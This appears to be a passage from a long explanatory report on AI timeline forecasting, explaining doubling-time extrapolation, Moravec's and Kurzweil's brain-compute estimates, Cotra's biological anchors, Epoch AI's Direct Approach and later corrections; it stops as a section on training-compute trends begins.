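# How single-number capability trends are turned into claims about transformative AI

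## How a trend line becomes a claim about transformative AI

Trend extrapolation forecasts a quantity by fitting a curve to past measurements and extending it. People have applied it to artificial intelligence since the 1980s, and some have concluded that computers will match the human brain around a certain year, that AI will take over programming by another, or that the world will change more than it did in the industrial revolution. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario based partly on extrapolated trends, predicted that superhuman AI would within a decade have an impact "exceeding that of the Industrial Revolution". No chart of AI progress measures such an impact directly, so forecasters add assumptions to the trend to predict it, and much of the disagreement over dates concerns those assumptions.

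### Metrics and doubling times

A metric is a single number used to represent how capable AI is. Some metrics measure what goes into a model, such as training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. Others measure performance. A benchmark score measures how well an AI does on a fixed set of test questions or tasks. A time horizon is the length of task that an AI completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into one scale.

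Several of these numbers have grown roughly exponentially, which means that they multiply by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. The doubling time, *d*, is how long the quantity takes to double. If the metric stands at *M₀* today, its value after a time *t* is

*M(t) = M₀ × 2^(t/d)*

A doubling time of seven months means 12/7, or about 1.7, doublings a year, which is growth of about 3.3 times a year. On an ordinary axis, this growth looks nearly flat at first and then rises steeply. On a logarithmic axis, where the step from 1 to 10 takes as much room as the step from 10 to 100, it is a straight line with a slope of 1/*d* doublings a year, where *d* is the doubling time in years. This is why so many charts of AI progress show straight lines, and why a forecaster can extend one with a ruler.

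Turning the formula round gives the date at which the metric reaches some chosen value *M\**:

*t = d × log₂(M\*/M₀)*

The forecast needs the metric's current value, its doubling time *d*, and the threshold value that counts as the arrival of transformative AI. The formula also assumes that *d* stays fixed. If growth is superexponential, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and the line on the logarithmic chart bends upward.

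### What the claims are about

The term "transformative AI" comes from Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. It roughly means AI that changes the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Karnofsky found this loose and added a longer definition, which AI can meet in any one of three ways. AI could do, unaided, all the work of the scientists behind some other technology that brings about such a transition. It could perform, at about the cost of human labour, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016 or more than half of world wages. Or surveillance, weapons or another technology built around AI could drive the transition directly. None of these requires AI with the full range of human abilities.

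Muehlhauser reported in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* that most people who encountered the short definition of the term misunderstood it, and *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) objects that it is far from obvious what change "comparable to the industrial revolution" would consist of. Transformative AI is a poor end point for a trend line because there is no agreed test for it, so forecasters usually aim at something narrower.

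One target of these forecasts is artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, takes AGI to mean systems that perform most economically valuable work at or above human level. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, uses a ladder of milestones. One is the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Superintelligence is near the top of the ladder. The group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines it as an AI that, at virtually all cognitive tasks, exceeds the best humans by twice as much as the best humans exceed the median professional.

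The choice of target can matter more than the amount of data. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date was 2047 for "high-level machine intelligence" and 2116 for "full automation of labor."

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it, and forecasters disagree about how long it will last. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) used an earlier starting point, measuring takeoff from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks (weighted by their economic value in 2020) to AI that could readily automate 100%.

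### The five steps

To make one of these claims, a forecaster measures something, fits a curve to the measurements, extends the curve, chooses a threshold value to represent the claimed ability, and argues from that ability to autonomy, economic change or takeoff. Each step needs its own kind of evidence, and strong evidence for one step does not support the next.

Evidence about a measurement has to show that the number tracks the ability people care about. Testers can keep their questions secret, since published ones may be in a model's training data, and they can check whether higher-scoring models also do better at real work. The test also has to be hard enough to leave room for scores to rise. On MMLU, a broad academic exam, leading scores rose from about 44% in 2020 to over 86% by 2024, as Sarma and colleagues recount, while human experts score about 90%. At that point models score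 so high that the test can't be used to tell them apart, a problem called saturation.

A precise metric can also miss gains from part of a model's training. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), explained in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss, which measures how well a model can compress text after the first stage of training, does not depend on the second stage, reinforcement learning. That second stage teaches models to write code and solve science problems, so a chart of loss would miss any gain from it. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

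A forecaster fitting a curve needs enough data points, over a long enough span, to tell one shape from another. METR's researchers fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the time horizon against each model's release date, which is equivalent to fitting an exponential. The line accounted for 98% of the variation. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, instead fitted a sigmoid to the 15 leading models in METR's data. A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that looks exponential at first, then passes an inflection point and levels off. Their inflection point fell on June 6, 2025, so on their curve growth had already begun to slow.

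The sigmoid had a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. This comparison favours the sigmoid because Ge and colleagues fitted it to minimise exactly this error, which the few largest and latest values dominate, while METR fitted its curve to logarithms. Ge and colleagues conceded that the two errors are not directly comparable and concluded that the data alone could not rule out either shape. New data can help. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model that was not among the 15, was measured at nearly five hours, which Sarma and colleagues put above even the exponential trend.

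To extend the trend line, the forecaster needs reasons to think that whatever drove the growth will keep driving it, such as plans for chip production, investment and hiring. A backtest also helps. It extrapolates from what people knew at an earlier date and compares the result with what happened. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts many benchmarks on a common scale, includes a backtest in which a straight-line forecast from September 2024 slightly underestimated the progress that followed.

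Choosing the threshold is usually the step with the least evidence. The best evidence would be a record of what models at each level of the metric can do in practice, but nobody has one for levels that no model has reached. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote of their earlier method that it was unclear what time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite value does.

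Some writers convert task length directly into capability. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) projects from a seven-month doubling time for task length to AI "roughly 5000 times more capable than GPT-4 by 2030". The arithmetic is sound, since 5,000 is a little over 12 doublings. But a model that can finish tasks 5,000 times as long is not 5,000 times as capable in any sense that anyone has defined, and the projection includes no example of a job that it could do and GPT-4 could not. The paper does add that the trend may not carry over to real-world tasks.

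The evidence for moving from a capability trend to its consequences for society comes mostly from field experiments, staff surveys, the history of earlier technologies and economic models. The original chart provides little of it. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages: a capability exists somewhere, people deploy it widely, and society measurably changes. In American manufacturing, productivity gains came two to four decades after the first adoption of electricity. Software spreads faster, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months, so the old lag may be a poor guide. Claims about autonomy need a separate argument, because a system could do most economically valuable work without setting and pursuing its own goals.

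Arguments that a trend leads to takeoff usually depend on AI automating AI research. If AI does a fraction *f* of the work almost instantly and people do the rest, the work goes 1/(1 − *f*) times as fast. Automating half the work doubles its speed, automating 90% makes it 10 times as fast, and automating 99% makes it 100 times as fast. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses this formula. It assumes an *f* of between 0.25 and 0.5 in January 2026, and its median date for passing 99% is late 2032. The note describes its inputs as "basically educated guesses" and lists the link between computing power and the share of real tasks automated as one of two key uncertainties.

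### A worked example

Suppose a metric is at 10 today and doubles every six months. Two forecasters agree on the data and the fitted line, but one thinks automated coding arrives when the metric reaches 1,000 and the other thinks it takes 100,000. Getting from the lower threshold to the higher takes about 6.6 doublings (log₂ 100), so their predicted dates are about 40 months apart.

If the doubling time is four months, both dates come sooner and the gap between them shrinks to 27 months. In a third case, the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before.

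| Growth of the metric | Months until 1,000 | Months until 100,000 | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 6 months | 40 | 80 | 40 |
| Doubles every 4 months | 27 | 53 | 27 |
| First doubling 6 months, each later one 10% shorter | 30 | 45 | 15 |

The gap between the two forecasters' dates is 6.6 times the doubling time, whatever the starting value. More data on the trend would pin down the doubling time but would not change the factor of 100 between their thresholds. The date for the higher threshold is also more sensitive to the doubling time. Shortening it from six months to four makes the nearer date 13 months earlier and the farther one 27 months earlier. In the superexponential case, the metric passes every finite value within 60 months, so the choice of threshold matters less and the shape of the curve matters a great deal. According to METR's note on the simpler model,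 the parameter for this shape could by itself move the AI Futures Project's date for an Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

Estimates of an AI's time horizon could realistically differ by a factor of 100 depending on the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) puts the time horizon on software tasks with easily checked results at about 20 times the figure for METR's own tasks, and treats well over 100 times as plausible. The analysis had earlier assumed a gap of about four times. Anyone who bases a threshold on such a metric first has to decide which kind of task it refers to.

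Lifland and colleagues made a real forecast of this three-number kind in August 2026. Their metric was coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they extrapolated uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a threshold of 20. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. Raising the threshold to 32, the median in the group's full model, adds less than four months. The present value affects the date more. Kokotajlo treated 1.04 as roughly a lower bound, based on a METR study whose results METR itself thought were too low. Starting from 1.04 would push the date to spring 2030.

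### Why people extrapolate

Trend lines are appealing partly because they have few inputs, so a critic can change one and see how the result changes. The calculation above has three parameters, compared with 33 in the full AI Futures Model and eight in METR's simplified version.

A trend line also yields numerical predictions that later events can contradict. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that quantitative measures of progress had moved at about 65% of the pace they had predicted in their AI 2027 scenario. By July, with more data, they put it nearer 75%.

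A trend line also restrains wishful judgment. *Zeroth and First Order Forecasting*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of a student who adds up the problems in an assignment and expects to need seven hours, although the last three assignments took between 12 and 16. Those past assignments are a better guide than the student's estimate. A trend line applies the same idea to things that change, by assuming that the rate of change will stay the same.

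Studies of old forecasts give some support to extrapolating trends. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, tested nine attributes of forecasts and found that only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative methods did better than qualitative ones, and short-range forecasts did better than long-range ones. Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, looked at 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had listed in 1967 as very likely by the end of the century. A panel judged fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely, but about 80% of those in computers and communication, which Albright credited to steady trends in cost and capability already visible in 1967. This is encouraging for forecasts of AI, which runs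 on the same kind of hardware, though it was easier to see in 2002 which trends had lasted than to predict in 1967 which would. Kahn and Wiener also only had to predict that certain inventions would appear, without saying what value of a metric would bring them about.

Until recently, there were few trends in AI itself to extrapolate. Karnofsky looked for usable ones in 2016 and found "little to go on" beyond comparisons of computers with the brain. By 2025 the AI Futures Project had benchmark trends to work with, and its best guess was that quantitative extrapolation had a better historical record than intuition alone.

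A trend line doesn't show what caused past growth, so extending it assumes that those causes will continue to produce growth at the same rate. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), a historical critique, finds that Mustafa Suleyman's 2023 book *The Coming Wave* turns this assumption into doctrine, at times treating exponential growth as a built-in property of technology. Ge and colleagues model capability as the product of several technologies, each of which follows its own S-curve. The product grows exponentially while all of them are growing. Its growth rate drops as each one levels off and reaches zero after the last one does, unless someone invents another. In this model, extending the trend line assumes further inventions.

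The causes of a trend can also strengthen. The AI Futures Project says that shortages of chips, money, energy and recruits could bend the time-horizon trend down, and that AI's own contribution to AI research could bend it up. In August 2026, even the most aggressive of its members' model-based forecasts gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November. That November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) concluded from a new METR estimate that AI had reached that speedup.

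## Computing power compared with the brain: Moravec, Kurzweil and the 2020 biological anchors report

Before AI had benchmark scores to extrapolate, forecasters had one long, steady trend relevant to AI, the falling price of computation. Several of them based their threshold on the human brain. They estimated how much computing the brain does, worked out when that much would become affordable, and expected machines to match people at about that time. Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil compared the brain with the computer that would run an AI. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra used the brain to estimate how much computation training an AI would take.

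### Moravec and the retina

Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, estimated the computing power needed to match the human brain in his 1988 book *Mind Children* and published a revised estimate ten years later. He started with the retina, the nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because biologists understood its function fairly well and roboticists had written programs that did a similar job.

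Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, estimated the brain's computing power by scaling up from the retina. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, each signalling an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image, and the retina processes about ten images a second, which makes ten million detections a second. Robot vision programs took about 100 instructions per detection, so a computer would need a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second), to match a retina. The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, so matching it would take about 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions a second. His 1988 estimate was ten times lower.

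Extending the retina estimate to the whole brain assumes that all nerve tissue computes about as densely as the retina does. Moravec checked the result against chess and memory. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, did the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer, about 1/30 of Moravec's figure for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov applied his brain to chess with an efficiency of 1/30, but nobody had measured that efficiency, so this is weak support. For the memory check, he guessed that each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses holds one byte, or 100 million megabytes in total. Computers had long had about one megabyte for each MIPS, so this implies about 100 million MIPS, in line with his figure for the brain.

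Moravec based his date on when the hardware would be cheap. The largest supercomputers of 1998 were within a factor of 100 of the brain's computing power, and he expected their successors to pass it within a decade. But he doubted that anyone would use a $20 million machine to make one artificial human when "millions of inexpensive original-model humans are available". He thought human-like machines would make economic sense once their hardware cost about $1,000. Computer capacity had doubled every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months in the late 1990s. At that rate, he wrote, suitable machines would appear in the 2020s.

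Moravec expected AI to follow the hardware because robot vision had done so. Programs could track a white line with 1 MIPS and follow a road with 100 MIPS, and 10,000 MIPS would let them find objects in clutter. In an exchange published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (1998), the economist Robin Hanson asked whose computer mattered for AI progress. If it was the typical researcher's, he argued, giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing the rest would greatly speed up progress.

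AI companies have since concentrated computing power in a few very large training runs. The price of a $1,000 machine was therefore the wrong budget for creating an AI, though a more reasonable one for running it. Moravec partly anticipated this. He expected robot makers to process the training data on factory computers, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as a robot's own, and then copy the results into huge numbers of robots.

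### Kurzweil and the singularity

The inventor Ray Kurzweil extended the price curve further. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) he estimated the brain's computing power at 2 × 10^16 calculations a second by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection. He expected a $1,000 computer to reach that around 2020 and machines to match human intelligence by 2029. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he lowered his brain estimate to 10^16, kept the 2029 date, and named 2045 as the year of the singularity, his term for technological change so fast and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly.

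The 2045 date also rests on a threshold. Kurzweil predicted that $1,000 would by then buy 10^26 calculations a second and that the world would spend about $1 trillion a year on computation. One year's purchases would total 10^35 calculations a second, a billion times his estimate for all human brains together. He gave little reason for placing the singularity at a billion times rather than a thousand or a trillion. The date also assumes that growth keeps speeding up. Getting from 10^16 calculations a second per $1,000 in 2020 to 10^26 in 2045 takes 33 doublings in 25 years, or one every nine months. If each doubling took 2.5 years, as Cotra later assumed, it would take 83 years.

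Moravec's hardware forecasts were more accurate than Kurzweil's. IBM's Roadrunner supercomputer reached 10^15 operations a second in 2008, well above Moravec's estimate for the brain and within the decade he had forecast. In 2022 Nvidia began selling the GeForce RTX 4090, a graphics card with a peak of about 8 × 10^13 operations a second, for $1,599, which is less than $1,000 in 1998 money. That is close to his forecast for the 2020s, although a card's peak arithmetic is not quite the same as the general-purpose instructions he counted. Kurzweil was too optimistic about price, since $1,000 spent on graphics cards in 2020 bought about 4 × 10^13 operations a second, several hundred times less than he had predicted.

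Cheap hardware did not bring human-like machines by itself. Somebody also has to train the software, which takes far more computation than running it.

### Cotra's anchors

Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, wrote the long draft report *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). She asked when an AI project could obtain enough computation to train a "transformative model", meaning a single model that would amount to transformative AI once many copies of it were running.

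In her 2020 biological anchors report, Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative model with 2020 algorithms, and then when someone could first afford it. She measured computation in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. To estimate the amount needed, she used quantities from biology that might approximate it, which she called anchors.

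The lifetime anchor is the computation a brain does while a child grows up. Cotra put the brain at about 10^15 FLOP a second, ten times Moravec's figure, and allowed a billion seconds, or 32 years, for a person to reach peak productivity, which gives 10^24 FLOP. She then multiplied this by 1,000 because the AI systems of 2020 needed far more data than a person does. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of that year, trained on about 100 human lifetimes' worth of reading.

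Cotra thought even 10^27 FLOP was too low. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft, took about 10^23 FLOP and roughly $1 million to train. If a few thousand times as much were enough to transform the world, she argued, some rich company would probably have done it already. She gave such low values less probability, which raised the anchor's median to about 10^28 FLOP.

The evolution anchor is the computation done by every nervous system since the first neurons appeared about 600 million years, or 10^16 seconds, ago. For most of that time the typical animal was tiny, so Cotra assumed that 10^21 creatures were alive at any moment, each with the brainpower of a nematode worm, about 10^4 FLOP per second. Multiplying the three numbers gives 10^41 FLOP. She thought a method needing less computation would very probably work. By her count, training AlphaStar to play StarCraft took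 less computation than one second of evolution.

The neural network anchors, of which there are three, borrow only the size of the brain. Cotra assumed a model that does about 10^16 FLOP per subjective second, the time in which it takes in as much data as a person does in a second. That is ten times the brain's rate, to allow for less efficient designs. At the usual ratio between computation and size, the model would have about 3 × 10^14 parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. The cost of training is then

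*training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α*

where *F* is FLOP per subjective second, *P* is the number of parameters, and *K* and *α* come from evidence on how much more data bigger models need. *H* is the effective horizon length, roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change made the model better. For predicting the next word it may be a second. For learning to run a company it may be years.

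Cotra called the horizon length *H* her biggest source of uncertainty and considered values from one second to 32 years. Much useful work, such as customer service or writing routine code, has a short horizon, and skills learned on short tasks may carry over to long ones. OpenAI's Dota 2 system played strongly after training with a horizon of about two minutes, although games last about 20 minutes. But a transformative model may have to learn new skills efficiently over months, an ability that evolution selected for over generations. In one simple model she tried, changing a single parameter from 0.2 to 0.8 cut the horizon from 4.4 years to 15 minutes.

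She therefore divided the range into short, medium and long horizons. The medium horizon has a median of 8.8 hours, or about 32,000 seconds. Her median of 3 × 10^34 FLOP is 10^16 FLOP a second times 32,000 seconds times about 10^14 training examples, or one example for every three parameters.

The genome anchor uses the same formula with a horizon of years but far fewer parameters, one for each of the 750 million bytes in the human genome. It assumes that evolution searched through compact genomes rather than all possible brains. Cotra doubted this because it implied that training a model with a mouse-sized brain to learn new video games quickly would have cost about $2 million in 2020, and nobody had managed it.

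### From an amount of computation to a date

Cotra used three inputs to forecast how much computation people could afford. The price of computation would halve about every 2.5 years and level off after falling a millionfold. Better algorithms would halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years, up to a limit that varied by anchor. Spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years until it hit 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. She based that ceiling on megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project.

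The medium-horizon anchor shows how this produces a date. Cotra expected a dollar to buy about 4 × 10^17 FLOP in 2025, so $1 billion would buy 4 × 10^26. The anchor requires 3 × 10^34 FLOP, which is 75 million times as much, a gap of 26 doublings. If algorithms double in efficiency every 2.5 years, they close two of those doublings by 2025, leaving 24. Cheaper chips add 0.4 doublings a year, better algorithms another 0.4 and bigger budgets 0.5, or 1.3 in total. Spending reaches its ceiling of 1% of GDP around 2042, with about two doublings left, and progress then slows to about 0.8 a year. The training run becomes affordable in about 2044.

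The same arithmetic gives a date for each anchor's median. For the long-horizon and evolution anchors, it omits Cotra's limits on algorithmic gains and chip prices, so those two dates are somewhat too early.

| Anchor | Median training requirement (FLOP) | Cotra's weight | Affordable in about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 5% | 2027 |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^31 | 20% | 2035 |
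| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% | 2041 |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% | 2044 |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10^38 | 15% | 2058 |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% | 2070 |
| More than any anchor | none given | 10% | not this century |

Cotra gave each anchor a wide probability distribution rather than a fixed requirement. For each year, she multiplied the share of each distribution that had become affordable by the anchor's weight, then added the results. The medium-horizon anchor, for example, contributes half of its 30% weight in 2044, when its median requirement becomes affordable. The sum rises slowly because the requirements span 13 orders of magnitude. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* gives the resulting probabilities as about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, though it lists the short-horizon weight as 15% and the long-horizon weight as 20%. The overall median fell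 in 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid false precision.

When Ajeya Cotra posted the draft for comment, in *Draft report on AI timelines*, she warned that the numbers were "very much in flux". She thought the model overstated the chance of very early dates, because it left out obstacles such as regulation, and understated the chance of late ones, because researchers would probably have found other routes by then.

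Outside forecasters might not have corrected Cotra's estimates in the right direction. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares her figures with those from a 2022 forecasting tournament, whose 169 participants included 80 superforecasters, people with strong records in earlier contests. The superforecasters' median forecasts implied that the price of computing would halve about every 4.1 years, compared with 2.5 years in her estimate. Using their price forecasts in the worked example delays the date by about three years.

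In August 2022, in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra moved her own median date for transformative AI to 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030 and 35% by 2036. She had come to think that a model could be transformative just by automating AI research, which is a lower bar, and that training on short tasks might suffice to produce such a model. Deep learning had also kept improving with scale. These changes shifted weight towards the anchors that require less computation but did not change the method.

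### Does the brain tell us anything?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejected the method itself in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* (2021). He pointed out that the brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody expects AI to arrive when engineers learn to supply a computer with 20 watts. He thought the brain's computation was no better a guide. He argued that the amount of computation an AI needs depends on how its designers build it. With a thorough understanding of intelligence, they could use far less than the brain does, but without it they might fail with any amount they could buy.

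Yudkowsky added that forecasters had tried this since Moravec without success, and that AI forecasters in any decade tend to predict a date about 30 years away. Scott Alexander described the dispute the following year in an Astral Codex Ten post titled *Biological Anchors: A Trick That Might Or Might Not Work*.

In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Open Philanthropy's Holden Karnofsky had already accepted most of the specific weaknesses that critics had raised. He still found the method useful, because a framework can be too crude to pick out a year and yet show that some periods are unlikely. If even very wasteful ways of training a transformative model become feasible this century, he argued, then transformative AI before 2100 is more likely than not. He made the same argument in a reply to Yudkowsky that December. In his plain-language summary, Cold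 Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI*, he said the method's many assumptions made it less reliable, but still called it the forecast he found most informative.

This is a fair defence, but of a weaker claim than the one most readers took away, which was a date near 2050. The upper bound relies on the evolution anchor, and *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* argues that Cotra's count is hard to treat as a ceiling. Repeating evolution would also mean simulating a world for the animals to live in, which takes far more computing resources than storing text or running an Atari game.

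The blogger Nostalgebraist made a different complaint, that the report was an elaborate wrapper around Moore's law, the long-running growth in the number of transistors on a chip. If computing power grows for long enough, it will reach any threshold. A reviewer of the draft argued nearly the opposite, that the model assumes very little, because someone who thinks the bottleneck is data rather than computing power can raise the requirement and slow the rate at which it falls. Both are right about the structure. The answer comes from the inputs, so the framework is only as good as the evidence for each of them.

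### What the report got wrong

In February 2026, Scott Alexander checked some of those inputs in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* on Astral Codex Ten. He drew on a 2025 report card by John Crox that compared forecasts by Cotra and Davidson with Epoch AI's measurements for 2020 to 2025. Their forecasts of spending and chip prices were close. A smaller error was leaving out the growing length of training runs. The large error was in algorithmic progress, which they expected to make each FLOP 1.3 times as productive every year, while the measured figure was 3.0 times.

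Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. Cotra and Davidson expected it to grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, but it grew by a factor of 10.7. That threefold annual gap compounds to a factor of about 230 in five years. Algorithms account for about three quarters of the gap on a logarithmic scale. Cotra assumed even slower growth after 2025, about 2.5 times a year in the worked example.

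Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress came mostly from a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI. They found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, had halved every 16 months. Cotra lengthened the halving time to two or three years because she thought researchers could optimise directly for a narrow test like that one but not for a transformative model. She wrote that, of the model's four main components, she had "spent the least time thinking about" this one.

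That adjustment explains less than a third of the error. A 16-month halving time is growth of only 1.7 times a year, still far below 3.0. The rest came from the choice of test. Alexander points to later research showing that measured progress varies by an order of magnitude with the difficulty of the task, and matching AlexNet's performance was an easy task. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) also supports the higher rate. It compared training compute with task length in two families of open models and estimated algorithmic progress at about 3.5 times a year.

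With corrected inputs, the medium-horizon requirement becomes affordable in 2030 instead of 2044. Algorithms improving threefold a year would have gained a factor of about 240 between 2020 and 2025, compared with a factor of four at Cotra's rate. That leaves a gap of 18 doublings in 2025. Growth of 10.7 times a year is 3.4 doublings a year, which closes the gap in about five years. Crox also got 2030 by putting Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model.

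The choice of anchor affected the forecast much less than critics expected. According to Alexander, keeping only the anchor based on a human-sized brain with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the result, because the extreme anchors roughly cancel out. He could not tell whether this was due to good design or luck.

Alexander also thinks Yudkowsky expected a paradigm change that has not come, since AI has kept improving along measurable trends. But Yudkowsky had said AI would probably arrive before 2050, either because deep learning succeeded quickly or because someone found a better approach first. The direction of that forecast looks right. The size of the correction also somewhat supports his main objection, because a requirement that falls 240-fold in five years depends at least as much on algorithms as on brains.

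Cotra's report would have been better with a wider range of values for its inputs. In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (2022), Hobbhahn argued that Cotra was overconfident because she gave price trends and algorithmic progress single fixed values. He thought transformative AI was most likely to arrive between 2025 and 2040. Cotra's report had given less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median forecast of early 2026. Sarma and colleagues find that forecasts based on computing power now centre on the 2030s, and they want outsiders to stress-test such models as critically as they do climate models.

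Crox's and Alexander's corrections concern only how fast effective compute grows. Nobody can check the compute requirement until a transformative model exists, but the low end can already be partly tested. On the corrected figures, the largest training runs of 2025 used the equivalent of about 10^29 FLOP at 2020 efficiency, ten times the lifetime anchor's median. No change on the scale of the industrial revolution had followed. At the same pace, the largest runs will pass the short-horizon median in about 2027.

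### The Direct Approach

In 2023 Epoch AI published a forecast that did not compare computing power with the brain. Its method, the Direct Approach, uses scaling laws, which are formulas that researchers fit to many training runs to predict how a language model's errors fall as its size and training data grow. Convergence Analysis' 2024 study *Now THIS is forecasting* explains the method step by step.

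The threshold comes from an imitation game in which a judge reads scientific text and has to decide whether a person or an AI wrote it. The longer the judge has to read before being 90% sure, the better the AI. Epoch AI assumed that if a judge could read a whole paper and still not tell, the AI is as good at that kind of work as a scientist. An AI that can automate science would be transformative. Epoch AI treated the result as an upper bound, because an AI might transform the world without being able to imitate scientists.

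The scaling law connects this game to computation. DeepMind's researchers trained over 400 language models and fitted the formula

*L = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28*

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. *L* is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. The 1.69 is the part that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The rest, the excess loss, is the trace that gives the AI away. Each token an ideal judge reads adds on average that much evidence, on a logarithmic scale, and being 90% sure means odds of nine to one, which takes ln 9 ≈ 2.2. So the judge needs about 2.2 divided by the excess loss in tokens.

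Human judges do worse than ideal ones, so Epoch AI included a slowdown factor, the number of times more text a person needs. For a 10,000-token paper and a slowdown of 50, the model must be good enough that an ideal judge would need 200 tokens, which means an excess loss of 0.011. Under the formula, reaching that loss takes at least about 3 × 10^32 FLOP of training compute. If people are better judges and the slowdown is only 5, the requirement rises to about 10^39 FLOP. Because the exponents in the formula are small, each tenfold reduction in the slowdown raises the requirement by 6.5 orders of magnitude.

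Epoch AI's 80% range for the slowdown ran from 6.6 to 433, which on this formula is a spread of about 12 orders of magnitude in computation, compared with 13 for Cotra's anchors. The Direct Approach removed the biological analogy but kept nearly all of the uncertainty, which now came from how well people can spot a machine's writing. An experiment could at least measure that ability, and Epoch AI sketched one.

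Epoch AI then ruled out computing requirements that past training runs had already met without producing transformative AI, and combined the rest with projections of spending, chip prices and algorithmic progress. It assumed that algorithmic progress would start at 2.5 times a year (0.4 orders of magnitude), much closer to the measured 3.0 than to Cotra's 1.3. This gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2025, 50% by 2033 and 79% by 2100.

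Convergence Analysis changed the settings to see how far the median would move. Narrowing the range for the slowdown to between 5 and 100 moved the median to 2039, and a range of 2 to 5 moved it to 2076. Requiring the AI to fool its judge for ten papers instead of one moved the median to 2057. The group considered none of these settings wildly implausible. Epoch AI presented the method as a theoretical framework and discouraged relying on the 2033 figure.

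The law also has to hold far beyond the models DeepMind tested and carry over from internet text to scientific papers. Like anything based on pretraining loss, it misses the gains from reinforcement learning.

In 2024 Epoch AI's researchers reconstructed DeepMind's data from a published graph and concluded that DeepMind's scaling formula did not fit it. DeepMind had trained its Chinchilla model on about 20 tokens of data per parameter, but the formula implied that 70 would be best. When Convergence Analysis put the corrected constants into a version of Epoch AI's code with somewhat different settings, the median date moved from 2054 to 2044 and the median requirement fell from 10^36 to 10^34 FLOP. The new requirement was about a third of the figure Cotra had reached from the size of the brain and a horizon of one working day.

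## Training compute and effective compute: from OpenAI's 2018 trend to Situational Awareness

Cotra and Epoch AI both had to forecast how fast the compute used in the largest training runs would grow, because that rate determines when a run reaches a given requirement. OpenAI published the first widely read measurement of that growth in 2018. Later forecasters added the gains from better algorithms and extrapolated the total to a date when AI could do a remote worker's job.

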